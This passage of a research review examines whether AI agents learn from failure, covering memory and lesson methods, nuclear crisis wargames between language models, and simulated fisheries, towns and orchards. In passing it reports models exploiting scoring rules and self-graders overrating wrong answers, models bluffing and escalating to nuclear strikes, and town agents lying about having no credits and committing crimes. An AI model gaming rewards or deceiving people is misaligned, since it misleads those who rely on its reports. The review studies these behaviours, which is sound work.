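| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% |

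The neutral instruction helped every model except Mistral Large 4, for which the small drop could be due to chance. But the failure in all these tests really was bad luck, and Nakayashiki did not test whether permission to change nothing would also stop a model from learning that a tool had permanently broken.

In some lessons, the agent did blame the sound decision. Grok 4.7 advised in one lesson against choosing a tool by its long-run average alone, even though the average was the best information available. But Opus 5.5 called a single failure "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)" in one lesson and recommended keeping the same tool.

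In other cases, the agent misapplied a reasonable lesson. After a failed backup, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that an agent should immediately switch to the other tool within the same run. In the next session, the model was starting a new run and nothing had failed yet, but it cited this advice and began with the worse tool, which had succeeded in 196 of 365 runs, compared with 309 for the better one.

Lessons from lucky successes had almost no effect. When the worse tool had happened to work, the agent chose it again 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with the unrelated note. One possible reason is that after a failure, ReasoningBank prompts the model to explain why the attempt failed, which presupposes that the agent did something wrong.

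Kimi K3 ignored a bare instruction to use the worse tool in all 1,024 cases, and Grok 4.7 ignored it in all but four, but both models still followed misleading lessons. A test that only plants bad instructions in memory would not have revealed the problem in these two models.

### Lessons outside their conditions

The backup lesson would have done no harm if the agent had received it only in the middle of a failed run. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sentry* that most lessons from failure are like this, useful only in certain situations. Advice to broaden a search helps an agent that keeps finding nothing, but it can distract one that has already found what it needs. In one of their WebShop cases, an agent with several such rules found a suitable product, kept comparing it with alternatives and never bought anything.

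Ji and colleagues first removed the lessons about failures from the notes produced with ACE, the method in which a model only adds entries. This raised the average reward on new WebShop tasks from 0.335 to 0.391. On Mind2Web Replay, a set of recorded website tasks, the share of steps completed rose from 0.562 to 0.643. On average, the harm these lessons did when they didn't apply had outweighed their benefit when they did.

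Sentry keeps the lessons outside the agent's context. A model monitors the agent's last five steps for problems such as repeated actions or claims that the observations don't support. If it detects one, it retrieves at most five lessons about that kind of failure and uses them to guide the next step. After ten more steps, it checks whether the agent has recovered, without access to the task's score, and stores a new lesson only if the agent has.

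Ji and colleagues tested the same fixed collection of lessons in different ways, using Qwen3.5-9B as the agent.

| When the agent saw the lessons | WebShop reward | Mind2Web Replay completion |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.251 | 0.533 |
| Only after a matching failure | 0.364 | 0.651 |
| After a matching failure, and also throughout the task | 0.296 | 0.599 |

The last two conditions differ only in whether the whole collection of lessons was always in the context, so the drop between them is strong evidence that lessons can harm an agent when it sees them at the wrong time. Agents still did better in both conditions than with no lessons.

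In another experiment, the researchers made two copies of the agent's exact state at each of 200 moments when Sentry had detected a problem. One copy received help and the other continued alone. Of the copies that received help, 60.5% recovered from the immediate problem, compared with 33.5% of those that didn't. The final score was higher with help in 74 pairs, lower in 25 and equal in the rest. Sentry judged whether each copy had recovered, but human reviewers agreed with it in about 82% of the cases they checked. These experiments used fairly small models, and larger ones may be better at ignoring advice that doesn't apply.

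Another approach is to test a lesson before storing it. In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) have a model write each lesson as a hypothesis with four parts: when it applies, what the agent should do differently, what should happen as a result, and how to check. The backup lesson, for example, would apply when a tool has just failed in the current run.

The harness gives the agent the lesson temporarily and runs three kinds of test, each with and without the lesson. Eight cases resemble the original failure, so the lesson should help. Sixteen are counterexamples, which look similar but where the lesson might mislead. Another sixteen are tasks that the agent could already solve. The harness stores the lesson $h$ only if it passes all three tests:

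$$\hat G(h) \ge 0.03, \qquad \hat P_{\text{fail}}(h) \le 0.05, \qquad \hat D_{\text{reg}}(h) \le 0.01$$

$\hat G$ is the average gain on the first group, on a scale from 0 to 1. $\hat P_{\text{fail}}$ is the share of counterexamples where the lesson lowers the score or doesn't have its expected effect, and $\hat D_{\text{reg}}$ is the average loss on tasks the agent could already solve. If a useful lesson fails because its condition is too broad, the harness may narrow the condition once and retest the lesson.

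In one run, the harness stored 104 of 380 proposed lessons. It rejected another 101 that had passed the first test by improving results on similar tasks. A system with only that test would have stored these too, although they failed on 22.8% of the counterexamples, compared with 1.3% for the stored lessons. When Tang and colleagues removed the counterexamples, the share of stored lessons that were harmful rose from 3.6% to 10.6%, and success on the website tasks in WebArena fell from 39.8% to 37.4%. Replacing the tests with a language model's opinion lowered success further, to 36.7%.

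A single failure among 16 counterexamples, a rate of 6.25%, is enough to reject a lesson. But a lesson that passes all 16 could still have a true failure rate of up to about 17%, at the 95% confidence level. Tang and colleagues prove that a stricter version of the rule, based on confidence limits, would control the true rates, but it needs more test cases. The method also requires both an automatic way to check success and many extra runs. With up to three proposed lessons per task and 40 cases for each, the harness may need 240 runs to learn from one finished task. That may be practical in a simulation that takes little compute, but not with a real catastrophe.

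### Training a model to write better lessons

Developers can train a model to write useful lessons instead of filtering them afterwards. Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Player to Master* for rock-paper-scissors and a simplified form of poker called Limit Texas Hold'em. Their system, MemoPilot, has a player whose weights never change and a second model that writes the player's notes. After each game, the second model reads what happened and rewrites the notes in at most 512 tokens. The notes contain an analysis of the opponent, a list of current beliefs with the confidence in each, and instructions for the next game.

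The opponents were language models that followed fixed strategies, such as setting traps in poker or copying a player's last move. The player could therefore learn how an opponent played and use that knowledge against it in the next game. This differs from a reset because the poker cards changed each time. A loss also did no lasting damage.

During training, the second model earned a reward that depended on the very next game. The system ran several copies of each series of games and compared their results:

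$$A_{i,t} = r_{i,t+1} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} r_{j,t+1}$$

Here, $r_{i,t+1}$ is the result of the game that follows the $t$-th set of notes in copy $i$, and $K$ is the number of copies. Notes that led to a better-than-average result became more likely. In poker, all the copies received the same cards at the same point, and the players in each match swapped seats and played the same cards again. This reduced the chance that the model would learn from a lucky deal.

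The table shows average scores over five games with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as the player. In rock-paper-scissors, the score is rounds won minus rounds lost, out of six. In poker, it is the number of chips gained or lost.

| What the player received | Rock-paper-scissors | Poker |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43 | −1.36 |
| Full record of earlier games | 0.02 | −1.22 |
| Reflexion | 0.61 | −1.27 |
| Notes from the second model before training | 0.21 | −0.23 |
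| The opponent's true strategy | 0.75 | −0.48 |
| A counter-strategy written by experienced human players | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| Notes from the trained model | 3.28 | 2.03 |

Knowing the opponent's true strategy helped the player surprisingly little, and in poker it still lost chips. This resembles the knowing-doing gap. The trained model's notes, however, contained instructions that the player could follow. The comparison with people is somewhat unfair because people wrote their advice once, from a description of the opponent, and could not revise it after each game.

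The notes also helped a much larger player, Qwen3-235B-A22B, which had taken no part in the training. Its score rose from 0.44 without notes to 3.27 with them in rock-paper-scissors, and from −1.46 to 1.31 in poker.

Cai and colleagues also tried rewarding each set of notes for the results of all later games. The poker score reached only 0.61, and training often collapsed, probably because later results depended too much on the cards. Jiang and colleagues succeeded in giving early attempts credit for the results of later ones, but their agent retried the same task, so what it had uncovered in one attempt was still true in the next.

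MemoPilot is slower to adapt when the opponent changes. In poker, its score fell from 2.03 to 1.76 when a new opponent arrived every five games, and to 1.21 when one arrived every two games. In rock-paper-scissors, five games against one opponent lowered the score against the next from 3.28 to 2.56. Cai and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, because notes that change little after one bad game are also slow to change when a belief recorded in them becomes false.

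A higher score in poker means better play because the aim is to win chips, but in many other tasks the score only roughly measures what people want. An agent that learns from such a score may find a way to raise it without doing the task properly. McKee-Reid and colleagues reported an early example in *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024), where GPT-4o and other models of that time attempted tasks repeatedly and reflected on their scores between attempts. Some of the models began to exploit the scoring rules without being trained to. In later work that Nakayashiki cites, agents that graded their own attempts scored wrong ones too highly, then stored and reused them. In both cases, agents can change course after a low score and end up behaving worse than they did in the original failure.

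## Nuclear crisis simulations

The agents that stored lessons usually lost no more than a purchase or a few poker chips. In a simulated nuclear crisis, a bad decision can destroy a country. But the models in the nuclear simulations face each crisis with no memory of earlier ones, so these experiments don't test whether remembering a catastrophe changes a model's decisions.

### Payne's tournament

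In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. One country had more warheads and better technology, and the other had a much larger army. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the other two models and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, a model assesses the situation, predicts its opponent's next move, and then chooses a public signal and an action. The signal doesn't have to match the action, so a model can bluff. Both players act at the same time.

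The players choose actions from a ladder of 30 options, which Payne adapted from the strategist Herman Kahn. Each option has a number, but the players see only the descriptions. Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for military targets near the fighting, and strategic ones for an enemy's cities and homeland.

| Value | Action |
|---|---|
| −95 | Complete surrender |
| −5 | Minimal concession |
| 0 | All forces return to their positions before the crisis |
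| 100 | All-out conventional war |
| 125 | Announcement that nuclear weapons are under consideration |
| 450 | Tactical nuclear strike on a military target |
| 725 | Several tactical strikes and a threat of strategic ones |
| 850 | Threat to strike major cities |
| 950 | Final warning before a strategic strike |
| 1000 | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres |

The player who acts higher on the ladder gains territory in proportion to the gap, so a player who holds back while the other escalates loses ground. A lead of five points wins the game. Strategic threats count for much less until someone has acted at 450 or above. Even an attack on the enemy's cities gains territory, unless both sides launch one on the same turn.

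In nine games, the models were told only that play would stop after 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the model that held more territory at that point won.

Within a game, each player saw what its opponent had signalled and done over the last five turns. If the opponent had taken a nuclear-level action that went far beyond its signal, the player saw a note of this for longer, and the note lost about 15% of its weight each turn.

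### What the 95% refers to

All 21 games included nuclear signalling by at least one side. The table shows how often each model reached four thresholds. Each model has 14 results because its game against itself counts twice.

| Model | Signalling (125 or above) | Tactical use (450 or above) | Strategic threat (850 or above) | Strategic war (1000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
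| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Press accounts applied the figure of 95% to different events. The headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies it to signalling, while Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that models used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Payne's paper gives both figures. Both sides signalled in 95% of the games, and at least one side reached the threshold for tactical use in 95%. The exception to the second figure was GPT-5.2 against itself, where neither side went beyond signalling in 40 turns. The second figure is higher than any single model's rate because it counts every game in which either side reached the threshold.

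The figure for tactical use may be slightly too high because it covers every action at 450 or above, including threats against cities. In three cases, a player made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. The figure also counts a single action in a long game as much as repeated strikes. According to *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, no model chose actions at 450 or above more than 11% of the time.

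### After the first nuclear strike

Nuclear actions seldom made the other side back down. The opponent moved down the ladder on the next turn after 25% of the 268 actions at 125 or above. For actions at 450 or above, Payne gives 18% in one analysis and 4 of 28 cases (14%) in another. Payne's essay on the study, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), applies the 25% figure to tactical use, which doesn't match the paper.

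When models de-escalated, they fought less intensely, but none chose any of the eight concessions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest action any model chose was to return all forces to their original positions, which happened 45 times, or in about 7% of choices.

The rules and scenarios discouraged concessions. A player who conceded while the other attacked would lose territory, and several scenarios included warnings that backing down would make allies defect or invite further challenges. The models' refusal to concede therefore shows how they play this game, but not whether they would also refuse in a crisis that rewarded compromise.

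### One deliberate strategic war and two accidents

Strategic nuclear war occurred three times, but only one of these wars was started deliberately. Gemini launched it on the fourth turn, after its opponent, GPT-5.2, had signalled a final nuclear warning three turns in a row and Gemini had concluded that a strike was coming. The players in that scenario had read that hesitation meant annihilation and that success required "decisive nuclear action".

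The other two wars resulted from a feature that Payne added to represent technical failures and unauthorised actions. Whenever a player chose an action at 125 or above, the software could replace it with one that was one to three steps higher. The chance was 5%, 10% or 15%, depending on how high the player had judged the risk of miscalculation. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning (950) in one game and several tactical strikes (725) in the other, and the software raised both to 1000.

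GPT-5.2's 14% in the last column of the table therefore consists entirely of accidents. The LessWrong essay criticises Payne for including them in the results and for designing accidents that could only escalate the conflict. Random errors in both directions would have simulated the confusion of a crisis without pushing the games towards war. But GPT-5.2 had deliberately reached 725 and 950 before the software intervened, so the accidents don't explain most of its escalation.

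Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. Only the player whose action had changed knew it was an accident, and no model told its opponent, although the prompts invited it to consider doing so. Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain what others do by their character instead of their circumstances. But the inference was often reasonable, because Claude exceeded its own signals in 60% to 70% of its actions above 200, far more often than accidents alone could explain.

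### Losing without changing course

Some players changed course during a game. Claude, playing against itself, was 3.95 points behind on the fifth turn and wrote that it could not win with conventional forces. It changed its strategy to escalate further, and two turns later it threatened the other side's cities, while its copy chose a much lower level of escalation. The player that had been behind won the game.

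GPT-5.2 rarely did this without a deadline. It lost all four open-ended games against the other models, and restraint never improved its position when it was behind. In one of those games, it wrote that its awareness of the situation was "not yet translating into strong corrective mechanisms". It described the problem but did not change its behavior, like the button-pressing models with a knowing-doing gap.

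GPT-5.2 won six of its eight games with deadlines and reached the threshold for tactical nuclear use in all eight. In a game over mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn and noted that there was "no future turn to recover", then used a tactical nuclear weapon and won. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, some of which openly encouraged nuclear action. The mineral scenario didn't mention nuclear weapons, so such encouragement can't explain every case.

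Payne describes no memory that carries over between games, so the study shows how models behave during a catastrophe, not whether they learn from one. For example, in two games against GPT-5.2, Gemini expected a much milder action on the final turn than the one GPT-5.2 chose. Gemini had no record of the first game when it played the second, so the repeated mistake is not evidence of a failure to learn.

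No published wargame appears to have let models replay a crisis knowing how the last attempt ended. A researcher could test this by restarting a lost game from its first turn against the same opponent, giving some players the full record of the loss and others nothing. An agent that learnt from the record might use nuclear weapons sooner, because GPT-5.2 would learn from its defeats in open-ended games that restraint loses under Payne's rules.

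### Restraint from a language

Even a model that has never lost a simulated nuclear war has been trained on accounts of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) compared the decisions of nine models given the same prompt in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese.

In Touchent's scenario, two countries compete for a resource called oranium. The model advises Alpha, the only country with nuclear weapons, and its instructions are to win. It reads a fixed history of nine rounds and makes one decision, in the tenth and last round. If Alpha launches a nuclear attack, it eliminates the other country, which can't retaliate, and wins immediately. The prompt doesn't mention civilians or ethics. Alpha is far behind in one version, level in another and far ahead in the third, where it would win without a launch.

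Each model made the decision 30 times in each version and language. The table shows how often the models launched in the five cases where the launch rate dropped most from English to Japanese.

| Model and Alpha's position | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, level | 93% | 17% | 90% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, far behind | 90% | 43% | 57% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, far ahead | 40% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
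| Gemini Pro 3.1, far ahead | 53% | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, level | 33% | 0% | 7% | 20% |

The other five models launched in most runs in every language, and four of them nearly always did. GPT-5.2, the most restrained player in Payne's open-ended games, launched at least 93% of the time. Touchent's scenario resembles Payne's deadline games in that the model has only one turn left to win.

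Touchent also varied the prompt language and the reasoning language separately, using Sonnet in the version where Alpha is far ahead. With an English prompt, Sonnet launched 93% of the time when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. With a Japanese prompt, the rates were 80% and 7%. A difference in translation can't explain the drop from 93% to 37%, because the scenario was in English both times. But adding the instruction to reason in English raised the launch rate from 40% to 93%, so Sonnet's decision is also sensitive to instructions unrelated to history.

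Touchent suggests that Japanese text carries associations with nuclear suffering. The Japanese prefix *hibaku* refers to people and things exposed to an atomic bomb, and appears in words for pianos, trams and trees that survived. In the version where Alpha is far ahead, Sonnet's reasoning included words such as "civilians" or "moral cost" in 80% of its Japanese answers and 43% of its English ones.

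These associations may restrain some models, but the experiment doesn't show that they do. Across 8,646 answers, the Japanese word for Hiroshima appeared once. French answers used moral language more often than Japanese ones (93%), and French lowered Sonnet's launch rate to zero in the same version. Most of Opus's drop also appeared in French and Portuguese. The strongest evidence for an effect specific to Japanese comes from Sonnet when the sides were level and from Gemini Pro, but Gemini Pro's Japanese answers called a launch unnecessary without mentioning victims. A more direct test would add an account of Hiroshima to an English prompt and compare the results with those from an equally long account of something else.

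Knowledge of a historical disaster can even lead a model to repeat it. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, mention a set of Napoleonic wargames in which France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever the situation in the game. They don't report how many games they ran. The real invasion destroyed most of Napoleon's army. League and Dawson suspect the models were reciting history instead of reasoning about the position.

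### Simple ways to reduce escalation

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Elbaum and Panter tested two kinds of change that need no retraining. They reused a wargame by Rivera and colleagues (2024), in which one model plays eight countries for 14 simulated days and chooses from 27 actions. Each action has an escalation score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. They used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and ran each condition ten times.

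| Condition | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, temperature 1.0 | 6.37 | – |
| Summary of research on escalation added | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Private planning about goals and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Private planning about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Elbaum and Panter call the planning prompts "reflection", but the model writes its reflections before it acts, whereas a Reflexion agent writes about what went wrong after a failure. The 50-word summary of research hardly helped. Having the model write its own ideas for reducing risk helped much more, perhaps because that text led directly to its choice of action.

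Lower temperature probably helps because it makes unlikely choices rarer, and one nuclear action can raise the average score sharply. The original setting produced about six nuclear actions across ten runs, and the de-escalation prompt produced none. Lower temperature would not help a model whose most likely move is dangerous.

Escalation still increased over the 14 days in the three conditions that Elbaum and Panter tracked day by day. By the last day, the escalation score was 11.1 with the original setting, 6.7 with the lowest temperature and 6.5 with the de-escalation prompt. They did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so a country could have kept its score low by giving up something it was supposed to protect. The results also come from one small model, so they do not show that a sentence about de-escalation would restrain the larger models in Payne's games.

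### What such wargames can show

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that treating games between language models as wargames is a category error. In their view, wargames exist to study human judgement under pressure, and much of their value lies in the debriefing, when players explain and examine their decisions. A game between models provides information about models but very little about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis.

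They also doubt that the escalation is surprising. Published writing on nuclear strategy deals mostly with threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. A model trained on this material has seen far less about ending a war or accepting defeat. That could help explain why no model in Payne's games made a concession, but it can't be the whole explanation, because in Touchent's scenario Claude Opus sometimes accepted certain defeat to avoid a launch when it reasoned in Japanese.

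Payne's claim is narrower than the headlines suggested. Payne writes that "No one proposes that LLMs should make nuclear decisions", but armed forces already use AI for analysis and advice, so it is useful to know how models reason about escalation. Models can also play thousands of games, which is impractical with people. Payne accepts that researchers must first establish where the models' reasoning matches human reasoning, and that 21 games are too few to draw firm conclusions about every pattern.

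Panda and Reddie accept that such games can reveal how models behave, and they praise Payne's design for having models predict and explain before they act. Their objection therefore matters less to whether an AI agent changes course, since that question is about the model itself. A more serious problem here is how much the results depend on the game.

League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, simulated a crisis between two nuclear powers with a long-standing border dispute. The AI players set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. They avoided war but staged nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In a third version, the researchers gave that side the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms, and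 the players used nuclear weapons.

These were separate versions of the game with only a few runs each, and League and Dawson don't describe giving the players any record of earlier runs. They suggest that escalation may come from a game's goals rather than the models, but acknowledge that their results can't establish this.

A much larger set of answers also suggests that the set-up matters. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues asked eight models to recommend actions in 76 escalation scenarios written by experts. Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of answers recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use, and no model recommended nuclear use in more than 1.9% of its answers. Two of the eight, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, had launched in at least 83% of runs in every version of Touchent's scenario, where Touchent instructed them to win and ruled out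 retaliation.

Jensen and colleagues asked models every question five times with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. A single game between two models in a given scenario is therefore weak evidence of how that pair would usually play.

Claude and GPT-5.2 played very differently under the same rules in Payne's open-ended games, so the model matters too. League and Dawson propose separating the possible causes by running one fixed version of a model through the same crisis a few hundred times. They would vary whether players had a set goal or chose their own, and whether they picked moves from a list or wrote them freely.

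## Simulated societies and shared resources that collapse

As in the nuclear games, agents in most simulated societies never start again with a memory of the catastrophe, because the experiment stops once the fish run out or the agents die. One exception is *OpenSocialJax*, in which agents exhaust an orchard and then start again in the same orchard with their notes. Other researchers have passed notes or strategies on to new agents, but only after ordinary failures.

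### A lake that can still recover

In Piatti and colleagues' simulated fishery, the stock can recover from a month of overfishing because the remaining fish double each month. If the five agents take 15 tons each from a full lake, the 25 tons left grow to 50. If each agent then takes only 3 tons, 35 tons remain and grow to 70. After another month at 3 tons each, the lake is full again. Agents that notice the decline can therefore change course without a restart, as long as their first catch hasn't emptied the lake.

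Piatti and colleagues reported in 2024 that only the largest models of the time, such as GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, kept the fishery going for the full 12 months. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues found the same pattern with three runs per model. Groups using GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o or the newly tested DeepSeek-V3 lasted 12 months. Groups using GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini or any of the Llama, Mistral and Qwen models ran out of fish within about two months.

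Many of these groups had no chance to respond to a warning, because the agents could not talk until after the first harvest. The five GPT-4o-mini agents each took 20 tons in the first month, which emptied the lake. When the researchers added one sentence stating how much the group could take before the stock shrank, agents running the same model averaged 10 tons each and lasted all 12 months. Piatti and colleagues call this universalization, because it prompts each agent to consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way. But the sentence also gives the safe limit, so the number may have helped more than the moral reasoning.

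Curvo and colleagues also mixed models in the same lake. In one conversation, a GPT-4o-mini agent called Luke had caught 20 tons, and a DeepSeek-V3 agent objected and proposed a limit of 10 tons each. Luke replied, "I realize now that if we all do that, the lake won't recover". The GPT-4o-mini agents did reduce their catches after such conversations, which is better evidence of a change than the reply alone, because a model can write an apology and go on overfishing. Groups with one GPT-4o-mini agent and four DeepSeek-V3 agents lasted 12 months. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, two of three runs collapsed within four months even though both agents cut back. The outcome also depended on which model the other agents used. Groups with one GPT-4o-mini agent and four GPT-4-turbo agents lasted less than four months on average.

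### Laws for a shrinking lake

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Gregory Rehm let the agents write binding laws. Each law is a short computer program that can limit catches, move savings between agents or remove a member from the group. Before the agents vote on a law, the software tests it on a copy of the game and shows them its immediate effects. A law that passes stays in force in later rounds.

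The lake always starts full, with 100 units of fish. In one version its capacity stays at 100, and in the others it falls over several rounds to 65 or 56. The five agents together need 35 units per round, but a lake with a capacity of 56 can supply only 28, which is enough for four agents. At that capacity, the group needs savings or fewer members, however carefully the agents fish.

Rehm tested eight models, mostly small or mid-sized, with five runs each. The table shows how often a group reached the twelfth and last round without anyone starving. Groups that had voted to remove a member could still count as successes.

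| Final capacity of the lake | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| 65 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 56 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

Laws seemed to help when there were enough fish, although that difference is no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. They made almost no difference when fish were scarce.

Scarcity did change the laws that agents proposed. Bills to remove members made up 14% of proposals when the lake kept its full capacity, 29% when it shrank to 65 and 23% when it shrank to 56. But the agents almost never passed these bills, enacting 3 of 117, 5 of 200 and 5 of 147, respectively.

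Many of these bills also went further than necessary. In the harshest version, 118 bills came with a test result showing who would have to leave, and 91 of them would have removed at least two members, often including the bill's author. Only one of the 91 passed. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that bill, which removed four of the group's five members, including the author, and three of those four voted for it. That group was the only one of the 40 to reach the end without starvation.

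Removal may have helped less when groups waited. All seven groups that first removed someone in rounds one to three survived without starvation, compared with one of the six that waited until round seven or later. However, the groups that acted early may have been in better condition to begin with.

To find out why agents rejected these laws, Rehm took one that had passed and changed when it would take effect. When the ballot named a member who would have to leave at once, 8% of votes were in favour. When the same rule would remove someone only if the stock later fell to a critical level, 55% were in favour. Hiding the name but keeping the removal immediate raised approval only to 15%, so the delay mattered more than the anonymity. Two thirds of the voters who saw the delayed version mentioned the removal in their reasons, so most had noticed it.

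Agents' statements about the ethics of removal were a poor predictor of their votes. In a separate experiment on a single removal law, they reported a moral concern on more than 90% of ballots in every condition. Yet when fish were scarcest, the share who accepted their own removal ranged from 2.5% among agents given a note telling them to put their own survival first to 91% among those given a note praising sacrifice for the community. The second note also promised a reward for the sacrifice, so the 91% figure probably overstates the effect of an appeal to duty alone.

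Two changes each raised survival in the harshest version from 2.5% to 27.5%: letting the models reason at length before they proposed laws and voted, and giving the group a shared reserve of 100 units at the start. With longer reasoning, all 11 successful groups survived by removing members. With the reserve, 10 of the 11 successful groups kept all five members. The experiment shows how agents respond to a decline, but no group started again after a collapse, so it doesn't show what agents learn from losing everything.

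### Repeated overloads

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), three or four agents decide separately each round whether to request one unit from a system that can supply only one or two. If too many request, the system overloads. The resource comes back in full every round, so there is no catastrophe in the sense of a permanent loss, and there is no reset. But a run lasts 30 to 100 rounds, so agents can fail dozens of times and learn from it.

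After each round, every agent was told how many agents had requested a unit, whether its choice had been the best, and its payoff. The payoff was +1 for requesting when the system had room or for holding back when it overloaded, and −1 otherwise. Agents also saw the number of requests in the last 5 to 10 rounds and their own past results. They could not talk to each other, and nobody told them that the other players were language models.

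With four agents and two units, the system overloaded in 72.5% of rounds when the agents used larger models (GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) and in 53.8% when they used smaller ones. If every agent had decided by coin toss, the rate would have been about 31%. Mori and Johnson conclude that more capable agents can make a shared system less safe.

The comparison with a coin is somewhat unfair, because the agents' instructions were to maximise their own payoff, not to prevent overloads. Suppose each of the four requests a unit with probability $p$. Requesting pays if at most one of the other three also requests, and holding back pays if all three do. A selfish agent has no reason to prefer either choice when these chances are equal:

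$$(1-p)^3 + 3p(1-p)^2 = p^3$$

This gives $p \approx 0.65$, and four agents that behave this way overload the system in about 57% of rounds. The smaller models therefore did about as well as independent selfish players would, and only the larger models did clearly worse.

Even the gap between larger and smaller models is uncertain. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that their runs also differed in the agents' personalities and in how they added randomness. Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. An overload with four agents requires at least three requests, so if 72.5% of rounds had an overload, the average agent must have taken part in one in at least 54% of rounds. But Mori and Johnson place 19 of the 20 agents from their four-player runs with large models in a group whose members averaged only 21%.

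Personality had a large effect. When three agents told to be optimistic shared one unit, the system overloaded in 89% of rounds. With three agents told to be cautious, it overloaded in 25%, close to the 26% expected if each had requested at random one time in three.

These averages cover whole runs, so they don't show whether overloads became less frequent with experience. Three of the 154 agents most clearly failed to change course, requesting a unit in every round and never receiving one. Each time, the feedback indicated that holding back would have been better.

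### Fifteen days in a simulated town

The agents in *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) had far more ways to respond to trouble. Ten of them lived in a simulated town for 15 days, with more than 120 tools and persistent memory. They could die if they ran out of energy or if the others voted to delete them. They could pass rules at a town hall. The starting rules banned theft, violence and arson, but the software still let agents commit them.

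The researchers built five such worlds with the same roles, rules and starting conditions, and changed only the models.

| Model | Alive after 15 days | Course of events |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | No crimes, and 98% of votes in favour of proposals |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | Crimes increased throughout |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | Violence and arson, with everyone dead within four days |
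| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | Few crimes, but no votes on any proposal |
| Mixture of all four | 3 of 10 | Crimes increased quickly, then levelled off |

Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times and report that events followed the same general course each time. But their figures come from one representative run per world, so they cannot be used to rank the models statistically.

Crime in the mixed world may have levelled off because the agents had learnt restraint. It may also have levelled off because seven of the ten agents died, especially since two agents using Gemini had committed 216 of the 237 crimes there. An agent's behaviour also seemed to depend on which other agents it lived with. Agents using Grok committed a crime in 4.6% of their actions when they lived among copies of themselves and in 0.4% in the mixed world, although only three of them lived there.

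After the deaths in the mixed world, one surviving agent using Claude built a monument to the dead. The survivors also approved a proposal to create a new member called Lux and spent several days preparing for its arrival, including writing a welcome protocol and publishing a letter. The town hall listed the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared. Such mourning and planning can look like a society learning from disaster, even when nothing that caused the deaths has changed.

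In the most peaceful world, the agents using Claude committed no crimes, but in 18 confirmed cases an agent asked others for credits and falsely claimed to have none left.

No agent came back after dying and no world restarted, so agents could apply lessons from other agents' deaths but not from their own.

### The same orchard five times

*OpenSocialJax* comes closest to testing whether the same agents remember a collapse and change course when they start again. Guo, Fang and colleagues put five agents in an orchard, where each earns points by eating apples. Apples regrow only while others remain nearby, and they regrow faster when there are more of them. Once the agents eat the last apple, nothing can grow back and the trial ends. The harness then restores the orchard with the same map and hidden rules, and the agents keep their records and notes. They play five trials of up to 400 steps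 each.

The researchers tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, in teams of five agents that all used the same model. Every team exhausted the orchard in every trial. For seven of the eight models, the orchard did not last longer as the teams gained experience.

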